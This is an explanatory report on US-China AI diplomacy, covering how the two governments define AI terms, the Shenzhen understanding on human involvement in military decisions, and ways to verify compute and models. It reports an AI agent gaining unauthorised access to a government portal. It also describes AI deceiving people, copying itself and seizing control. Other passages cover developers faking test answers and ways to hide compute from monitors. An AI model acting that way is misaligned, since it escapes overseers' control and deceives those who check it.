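| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | Lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations | Whether a ban would affect weapons that armies want |
| Human control | People make informed decisions, can judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have trained on | AI "always remains under human control" | Whether approving a machine's choice is enough |
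| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | AI gathers resources, copies itself and tries to take power from people | Whether a small failure counts |
| Strategic stability | Neither side has a rational reason to start using force | Mainly cooperation, with limited competition, manageable differences and the prospect of peace | Whether trade and Taiwan are part of the subject |

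People who speak the same language also define AI terms differently. The American glossary defines an existential risk as a risk that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. AI researchers usually reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse humanity could never recover from. Under the glossary's population test, a disaster that harmed everyone in China and nobody else would not be existential, because China has about 17 percent of the world's people.

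### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents and malfunctions, from security, which concerns people who intend harm. A hospital has a safety problem if its AI system deletes records by mistake, and a security problem if a hacker makes the system delete them. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so listeners have to work out from context which one the speaker means.

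In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the *anquan* risks of AI (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). The Chinese government's English version has "safety risks", but Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), also citing Xinhua, uses "security risks". *Anquan* can mean either. The Chinese text appears on the website of China's internet regulator, whose full name also contains *anquan*, in a phrase that means "cybersecurity".

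If Xi meant safety, the obvious next step would be for engineers to share what they know about how models fail. If he meant security, the subject would also include hackers, terrorists and perhaps each government's suspicions of the other. In September he had asked the two countries to prevent the misuse and malicious use of AI, which English speakers would usually call a security matter. At the Brookings event, Qian avoided the problem by saying "safety and security risks".

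The difference matters because Washington wants to treat safety and security separately. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. American officials justify such controls on national security grounds, and they can propose cooperation on AI safety in the same week without contradicting themselves. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese official who hears the proposal through an interpreter may reasonably ask why the US cites *anquan* as a reason to withhold chips while offering to cooperate on it.

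Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar in the Track II dialogue, thinks safety is the easier subject because it is more technical and nobody wants AI to get out of control. Talks on cyberspace had focused on how responsible states should behave, which was hard to verify, and governments ended up accusing one another of breaking the norms. If he is right, negotiators would do well to avoid the general word and name the harm they mean, such as a malfunction, a theft or an attack.

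### Autonomous weapons

China's 2018 paper lists five characteristics of the weapons China wanted the UN talks to address. They carry enough force to kill, operate without human intervention or control throughout the task, and cannot be stopped once they have started. They also kill and injure regardless of the conditions and the target, and they learn from their surroundings, so their abilities grow in ways people did not expect.

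Few weapons would meet all five conditions, and armies have little reason to want one that does, because commanders need to be able to call off an attack and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons. In a second paper, in 2022, China used similar characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Weapons in its "acceptable" class can be highly autonomous as long as people can still suspend them and their use complies with the law.

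The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the American glossary quotes, defines autonomous weapons much more broadly, as any that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator is watching and can override them. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons or set a single level for all of them. An officer can exercise that judgment early, for instance when deciding where and when to launch.

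For example, an officer might send a drone to circle over a chosen area of a battlefield for two hours and dive into the first enemy radar it finds. In the American sense, the drone is an autonomous weapon because no person approves the particular radar. It is lethal, but it lacks at least three of the other characteristics China lists, since the officer can recall it, it attacks only radars, and its software does not learn or change during the flight. Neither government's rules would forbid it.

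The two governments could therefore allow much the same weapons while appearing to disagree about principle. China can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up the drone, but an American using the Pentagon's definition would think China had offered to give up a great deal. Chinese diplomats can present the United States as the less responsible power when it declines to join such a ban, even though the American rule on human judgment applies to more weapons than China's proposed ban does.

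The American experts also define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate that the Pentagon's rule does not use. Their definition has three parts:

- People make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and its operators have the training to control it effectively.

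Under this definition, an officer who approves each target after a two-second glance has probably not exercised meaningful control. The directive's wording might allow such approvals during a missile attack, because someone could argue that there is no time for more judgment.

### When is AI out of control?

The American experts describe loss of control as a situation, which can be small and temporary, in which people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The causes may include misalignment, where the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and an ability to deceive people or copy itself. China's 2024 framework describes a larger risk, that AI could in the future acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

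*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Under the American definition, this was a loss of control only if people were unable to direct or oversee the agent. The definition is unclear about whether it applies if they could have stopped the agent but weren't watching. The incident falls well short of what the Chinese framework describes. A negotiator who proposes discussing loss of control could therefore mean either events that have already happened or a danger that may be decades away.

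The glossary has a separate entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which an AI could contribute to even if it works as designed and always obeys its operators. In one version, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. In the other, a government uses an AI-powered weapon, perhaps deliberately, and the two sides can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict or whether the enemy's escalation is intentional.

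Xi's wording has varied. In the Chinese report of the September talks, he asked for human *guankong* of AI technology, a word that combines managing and controlling. The Chinese report from Shenzhen uses *kongzhi*, the ordinary word for control, when referring to AI, and uses *guankong* for managing disagreements between the two countries. In September he also spoke of keeping "the development of AI" under human control, as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A government could do that through laws and licences and still let a finished system choose targets.

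### Strategic stability

The American experts define strategic stability as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. An American official who asks how AI affects that stability is probably thinking about weapons. For example, software that located enemy submarines could make a surprise attack more tempting.

Chinese officials in 2026 used "strategic stability" to describe the relationship as a whole. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Xi said in September that this meant working towards a mainly cooperative relationship, with limited competition, managed differences and the prospect of peace. By November the Chinese version also listed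 "respect" as a basis, a word Chinese diplomats often use to mean respect for China's position on matters such as Taiwan.

Two Chinese scholars read "strategic stability" just as broadly in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that American handling of Taiwan bears directly on it. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, linked it to trade and urged Washington to address the friction caused by its new chip rules. Global Times is a state newspaper, so their comments probably reflect a reading the government approves of.

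The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability." An American arms-control official might expect the plan to cover missile warnings and military AI. A Chinese official could use it to object to arms sales to Taiwan or limits on chip exports, and would have grounds to say that Washington had accepted the phrase, since the White House did so in May without defining it.

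### Super intelligence or AI?

The most visible difference appeared in September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House and China's State Council each announced a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews quotes both texts, which are so alike that the two governments must have worked from a common draft.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
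|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

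The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text says the two sides have agreed to create it. One text says "by November", which would allow a meeting in October, and the other says "in November", which would not. These differences had few practical consequences. Neither text defines AI, SI or an incident.

Trump disliked the word "artificial" and had begun to call the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use his term instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not say that China would adopt it. The State Council's text, published the same day, uses only the term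 "AI".

In Xinhua's later Chinese report from Shenzhen, Xi talks about artificial intelligence, while Trump proposes more cooperation on "super intelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*). Xinhua's English report leaves out Trump's proposal, so its readers would not learn that he used a different term. The SALT II treaty handled a similar problem by recording both countries' names for the same bomber. The September texts do not pair the two terms this way, but anyone who compares the texts can see that SI and AI refer to the same thing.

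The American term is awkward because "superintelligence" already meant AI far beyond human ability. The Chinese translation, *chaoji zhineng*, does not remove the ambiguity, since it is also the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the technical meaning widely known. If a future agreement limited "super intelligence" without defining it, one side could apply the limit to every chatbot, while the other could say it applies to nothing because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

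An article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, mixes two meanings of "superintelligence". VOA uses "SI" for AI in general, but quotes Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of losing control to a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans. It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", which in the administration's vocabulary would mean banning all AI. The article reports Trump's statement that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". Trump was talking about an industry, but a Chinese analyst who took the word in its technical sense might conclude that American companies were about to build the system that, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a rival would have reason to sabotage.

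Chinese experts may be especially likely to dismiss the term AGI as exaggeration. Ryan Hass, who moderated the Brookings event, observed that the Chinese team was more sceptical than the American one about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong Ting attributed the difference to philosophy. She said Chinese thinkers see intelligence as an endless accumulation of experience, while the Western tradition also recognises knowledge beyond experience, which makes a complete AGI seem more achievable. Her explanation is hard to test, and it does not explain why many American researchers are sceptical too. She also noted that Chinese researchers and companies focus on practical applications, which fits what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found in Chinese policy.

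The difference in names is, for the moment, probably less dangerous than the double meaning of *anquan*. Each government knows the other uses a different name and has publicly said so or printed the other's term, so the difference is close to common knowledge. A misunderstanding about *anquan* can go unnoticed because the English translation always looks complete.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

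Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

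Bessent's versions would permit different things. The table applies them to four imaginary cases.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finds and destroys one truck by itself | Forbidden, unless launching the drone counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general starts an air campaign, and software then picks 1,000 targets that nobody reviews | Forbidden if each attack is a decision | Unclear | Allowed |
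| An officer has ten seconds to approve each target that software proposes | Depends on "involved" | Depends on "autonomous" | Allowed if a person launched the operation |
| Software starts an air campaign without anyone's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the last case has a clear answer in every version, and it is the least likely, since neither government has shown any wish to let software start a war. In the other cases, the answer depends on what "involved" means. It could describe a commander who studies the evidence and decides, a lieutenant who clicks to approve, or an engineer who set the rules months before. The American experts' definition of meaningful human control requires the person to be well informed, but none of Bessent's versions does.

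"Major" is just as open to interpretation. One strike on an empty airfield might count because it could start a war, while a hundred small strikes in a war already under way might not. Bessent did not say whether a cyberattack counts as a military operation. The principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024 was clearer because it concerned a single decision that officials on both sides can recognise, whether to use nuclear weapons.

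According to Xinhua's Chinese and English reports, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither report mentions military decisions. His statement could include weapons, but it could equally refer to a chatbot or a power grid. Both reports list the action plan for strategic stability as something the two sides agreed on, and present human control separately, as something Xi called for.

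Xinhua's English version also omits Trump's remark about super intelligence, so an omission from a Chinese report does not amount to a denial. Bessent was part of the American delegation and may well have heard the exchange he described, but according to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That declaration reaffirmed an old formula, which is easier than agreeing on a new one.

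The people in the room may not have been able to go into detail. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通* names foreign, finance and trade officials from both governments among the participants, but nobody from either defence ministry. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some limits on superintelligence, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong report *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026). HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, gives the same answer but uses "safeguards" where the Hong Kong report uses "limits". A safeguard can be a test or an off switch, and does not have to limit what a system may do.

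Trump has also said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. He was objecting to regulation, while Bessent was talking about command over weapons, so Trump's statement need not contradict what Bessent reported. Their usage shows that "control" has at least two meanings in American English as well, and Xi's sentence could be read either way.

The vagueness may have made it easier for the leaders to agree, as it did in some of the nuclear talks. But it worked best in those talks when neither side expected to act on the disputed meaning soon, and both militaries are already adopting AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders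 under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Liao also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The Track II dialogue has experimented with some, written by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, in which an AI system caused an accident and participants could not tell which country the system belonged to. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Schneider found that the exercises revealed misunderstandings as well as shared fears. Officials could use the same method on the Shenzhen understanding. Each delegation would separately write down whether a human was "involved" in each of a dozen cases, and the two would then compare answers.

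## What could each side disclose about its AI, and what could the other check?

Even if Washington and Beijing used every term the same way, they would still have to decide what to tell each other. They could disclose as little as a general statement of when their armies would rely on AI, or as much as a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

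The table lists five kinds of information, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Information | What a rival would learn | What it could do with this | Could it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military doctrine and red lines | When software may act without a person's approval | Plan attacks that stop just short of the line | Hardly at all before a crisis |
| Safety frameworks and testing methods | Which dangers the other side looks for, and who can stop a release | Look for dangers that the tests miss | Partly, from published rules and interviews with staff |
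| Results of dangerous-capability tests | What the best models can do, and where they fail | Attack the weak points, or speed up its own work | Only with access to the same model |
| Size of data centres and training runs | How fast the other side can build models, and where | Choose targets for sabotage or export controls | The buildings, but not the work inside |
| Model weights | Almost everything the model can do | Copy the model and remove its safeguards | Yes, for that model |

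Satellites can photograph data centres regardless of what their owners disclose, but for everything else in the table, the easiest information to check is also the most dangerous to share.

### Doctrine and red lines

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without revealing how to build more dangerous AI or how capable their countries' systems are. One suggestion is to seek agreement on red lines for developing or deploying AI.

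Even a general statement of doctrine could help a rival. If a government promises that an officer will review every response to a cyberattack, an attacker knows it has at least a few minutes before any response.

The promise is also very hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which its owner could change the day after an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to monitor activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but notes that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A rival would have to judge the doctrine from exercises and from conduct in past crises.

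### Testing methods and results

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. He proposed that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks (Singer, 2026). They would compare ways to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. They would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. Singer wanted the American government to consult AI companies about what it could safely say, while remembering that the companies have interests of their own.

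Test prompts are sensitive because one that makes a model reveal dangerous information may also work for an attacker. But without them, a rival cannot easily judge how hard the test was. Suppose a company reports that its model refused all 1,000 requests for help in making a virus more contagious. The result means a good deal if virologists spent months writing the requests, but very little if interns wrote them in an afternoon. A rival could tell the two cases apart without seeing the prompts if the company disclosed who was on the red team, how long they worked and whether they tested the model with its safeguards off.

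Guest and Williams found a similar difficulty in safety research, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This makes the model easier to steer, including for someone who wants to use it in an attack. They recommended subjects with fewer such side effects, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

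Test results reveal more than methods do. Guest and Williams describe three ways a rival might exploit them. If the rival learned that a country had excellent AI for cyber defence, it could invest in better attacks or compete in another field. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was unreliable, it would know what to target. And if it became certain that a country lacked some military capability, it might take bolder risks.

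A government could reduce these dangers by reporting only that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, such as finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw without help. Its rival would learn that the model had a dangerous capability but not how far ahead the developer was.

Checking a result requires access to the model. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise outsiders testing its public product and fake the answers. Rival laboratories can still compare some results. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Agreement between laboratories in rival countries is better evidence than an assurance from either government.

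### Notice of large training runs

The two governments could also announce large training runs in advance, much as Washington and Moscow announced missile tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any run above a set amount of compute and let a joint technical body monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if each fears being surprised and neither expects a short lead to become permanent.

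The monitors might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. An announcement alone would reveal less, but a rival could not be sure that it was complete. If a government discovers an undeclared training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

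### Two questions about a technology

Daley draws on Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who ask two questions about any technology that states might want to limit. The first is whether an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and the second is how deeply the armed forces and the economy depend on it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more than they came to check when the technology is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

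A missile silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with the rest of the economy, so a visit to one reveals few other secrets. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant to find out which, and may see trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Nuclear fuel lies in between. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but the industry is isolated enough that inspectors learn little about anything else.

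Daley places the large computing clusters that train frontier models somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. The buildings are easy to spot, but the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The models are closer to the fermenter, because an inspector would have to study one in detail to tell what it was for. That access will expose more unrelated secrets as more businesses and military units adopt AI. This gives both governments a reason to check buildings and chips before models.

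### What the outside of a data centre shows

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of how much an outsider can learn, because its owner, SpaceXAI, has published figures to check estimates against. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November, ranks it second in the world. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

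Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines satellite images with the company's IPO filing. The first part of the site to open had about 110,000 Nvidia chips and drew an estimated 239 MW. The site's total speed works out to about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for each chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 239 MW ÷ 110,000 | 2.17 kilowatts |
| Number of chips | 946 MW ÷ 2.17 kilowatts | about 435,000 |
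| Peak speed | 435,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 2.2 × 10²¹ a second |
| Capacity in 90 days | 2.2 × 10²¹ × 7.78 million seconds | about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations |

The filing lists at least 440,000 chips, so the estimate is close. But Epoch AI also used the filing to estimate the power, so the check is not independent. Its estimate from the cooling equipment alone was about 850 MW, which would give about 390,000 chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates for data centres in general to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

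No real project would get the full 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations, because chips spend time waiting for data and many calculations use larger number formats that run more slowly. If Colossus 2 averaged a third of its peak speed, it would perform about 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. At that rate, it would take about 38 hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which an American executive order temporarily required developers to report models (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

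The calculation works only if the analyst knows what kind of chip the data center uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares sites in H100-equivalents, units equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia draws 170 MW, 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2, but has only 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent as much computing capacity. An analyst who assumed the site used Nvidia's newest chips would have estimated 200,000.

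Estimates for Chinese sites also change. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Horinger's main type of chip from 118,000 to 104,700 (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Its analysts judged whether the buildings were in use by looking for spinning fans on the cooling towers, water vapour above them and cars parked outside.

These methods can estimate the most a site could compute, but not what it is computing. Three companies use Colossus 2, and its 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations could go into one training run, 170 runs at the old American reporting threshold, or answers to customers' questions. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, and currently has no plans to train models on them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot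 know how China uses its compute without something like a requirement for providers to identify their customers.

Capacity is an even poorer guide to what the finished model can do. A developer with better methods can build a stronger model with the same number of operations. Daley notes that some models also gain new abilities when they use more compute to work out an answer, without any new training run to declare.

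### Ways to check what happens inside

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove: that its models came from the data and code it declared, that they have the properties it says they have, that it has accounted for all the work in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so a system that proves three of them perfectly may still fail.

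The table covers the main proposals of 2025 and 2026. The readiness estimates come mostly from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Method | How it works | How ready it is | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Records and inspections follow each chip from the factory to a declared site | Factory inspections could start within a year | The size and location of a country's computing capacity |
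| Monitoring on the chip | Built-in security features certify what the chip has done | Basic features exist, but treaty use needs research | Little if the design is sound, and potentially everything if it has a back door |
| Network monitoring | Devices record the data that passes between chips or leaves the building | Needs research and some new hardware | Models and data, if someone compromises a device |
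| Power meters and other sensors | Instruments outside the chips measure their activity | Needs research and separate, trusted computers | When and how hard a laboratory is working |
| On-site inspection | People and cameras watch declared sites | Has precedents in nuclear inspections | Layout, staff and unrelated projects |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer questions | Could start with little preparation | Whatever the staff know, unless the questions are narrow |

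Intelligence agencies would also keep working as they do now. Their findings may be accurate, but publishing them risks exposing sources, so the findings are hard to use as proof to anyone else.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include a chip registry. New advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A complete registry would also need records from the Chinese factories that supply Huawei.

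Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but only 15 percent to a particular site. Its site survey covered only large facilities, so a determined government could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work could probably identify the owners of all but roughly a million chips.

They think finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail as developers learn to do more with less compute. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, mainly by their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 of these chips has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. At a third of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months, the size of training run that American developers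 once had to report. Such a run could therefore take place near the limit of what satellites can find, even if nobody disguised the building. The 10 MW limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Some chips have a protected area that runs software and issues certificates even their owner cannot forge. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a more developed version could let a company prove that it had run a certain safety test, or kept its training below a compute limit, without revealing the model. The feature on Nvidia's H100 comes closest but still needs research before governments could rely on it. They would also have to trust the manufacturer, and Washington and Beijing would each have obvious reasons to doubt certificates from the other country's chipmakers, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

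**Network monitoring.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but an inspector cannot reconstruct the data from it. If a question arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The method deliberately does not address undeclared sites.

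An operator cannot use software to change the readings of a power meter outside the chips. But the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a company declares 100 units of work, and work of that kind can take from 1 to 2 joules a unit. An inspector would therefore have to accept any total up to 200 joules. If the company does the declared work with 100 joules, it can use the other 100 for secret work, provided the machine has time left.

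Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. When they assumed that every unknown favoured the cheat, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. An operator may not be able to reach that limit in practice, but the researchers found a way to hide at least 41 percent. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which include the right to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 percent.

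Over 90 days, 5.9 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity is about 10²⁷ operations, ten times the old reporting threshold. Newer chips may behave differently from the A100, but meters alone are unlikely to be enough at the largest sites.

**On-site inspection.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes continuous checks at declared sites. Where these cannot give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. A shutdown is easier to verify than a limit on how the chips are used, just as the INF Treaty's complete ban was easier to verify than a limit on missile numbers would have been. But neither government is likely to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle unless it thinks the danger is extreme.

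Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose a secret project needs 200 people. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. If managers choose more loyal staff and each person's chance falls to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent. Fear of punishment could lower it further, since a government that wants to cheat also controls the police. For this reason, Baker and colleagues examine how to protect whistleblowers from their own state.

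After reviewing all these options and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually become confident in their checks. But they expect that cheats could evade monitoring on or near the chips until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that are ready soonest therefore rely on people, and nobody yet knows how much assurance those methods would give.

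### How much checking is enough?

In 1963, during talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the Americans asked for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they did not set either number. Daley uses the episode to show that each government made a political choice about how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

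Daley expects the same argument over AI, made worse by a vicious circle. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, so doubts remain. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. Better AI could add to the problem, because a tool that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records. An analyst might infer how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of routine reports, especially by comparing them with its hiring and electricity use. The inspecting government could also store the reports and study them again later with better tools.

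His remedy is to let the inspected side see exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. He also wants independent experts to test monitoring systems without publishing instructions for evading them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly acknowledges that work on verification could serve as a guide for evaders.

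### What published models and papers reveal

When a company publishes a model's weights, a rival government can examine the model without a treaty. Its experts can run the model on their own computers, test it for dangerous abilities and see what it does once they remove the safeguards. The developer cannot tell that they are testing it or secretly replace it with a safer one. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies have published weights, while the largest American developers have mostly kept the weights of their best models private, so Americans can learn more about Chinese models from published weights than Chinese researchers can about American ones.

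The weights reveal a model's size but not how much compute its developer used to train it. A common rule of thumb for simple designs is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10²⁶ to train on 30 trillion. Both runs would produce files of the same size, but the American reporting rule would have covered only the larger run.

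Developers' papers often give such details, but outsiders must decide whether to believe them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the Chinese company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claims. The article also analyses a leaked transcript for clues about DeepSeek's computing resources, since the company's published weights reveal little about them.

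Published weights do not show whether a company has a stronger unreleased model, or how the army uses either one. Publication is also a drastic way to reassure one rival, since it gives the model to everyone and cannot be undone. For a dangerous model, Baker and colleagues suggest a more limited method, in which inspectors would run agreed tests on a small group of computers that both governments have secured, and would learn the results without taking the weights away. Nobody has yet built such a facility for this purpose, and it could test only the models that a government admits to having.

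## Which channels exist between Washington and Beijing, and what have they produced?

Inspections and joint tests of models would require a treaty, or at least regular meetings between officials. The American and Chinese governments have confirmed only two official meetings on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Experts from both countries have met far more often. The two militaries have their own channels, but the public accounts of their 2026 meetings do not mention AI.

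### Talks between experts

The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the two teams at first. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official from 2021 to 2023, later led the American team. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams met in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The ninth round was in Munich in February 2024, so the teams have met about twice a year, even during the pandemic.

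Apart from the glossary, the main written result is a short list of shared views that Brookings published in spring 2024. The experts agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control" and that people, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already accepted the laws of war, and "appropriate" is vague, so only the nuclear point clearly rules something out.

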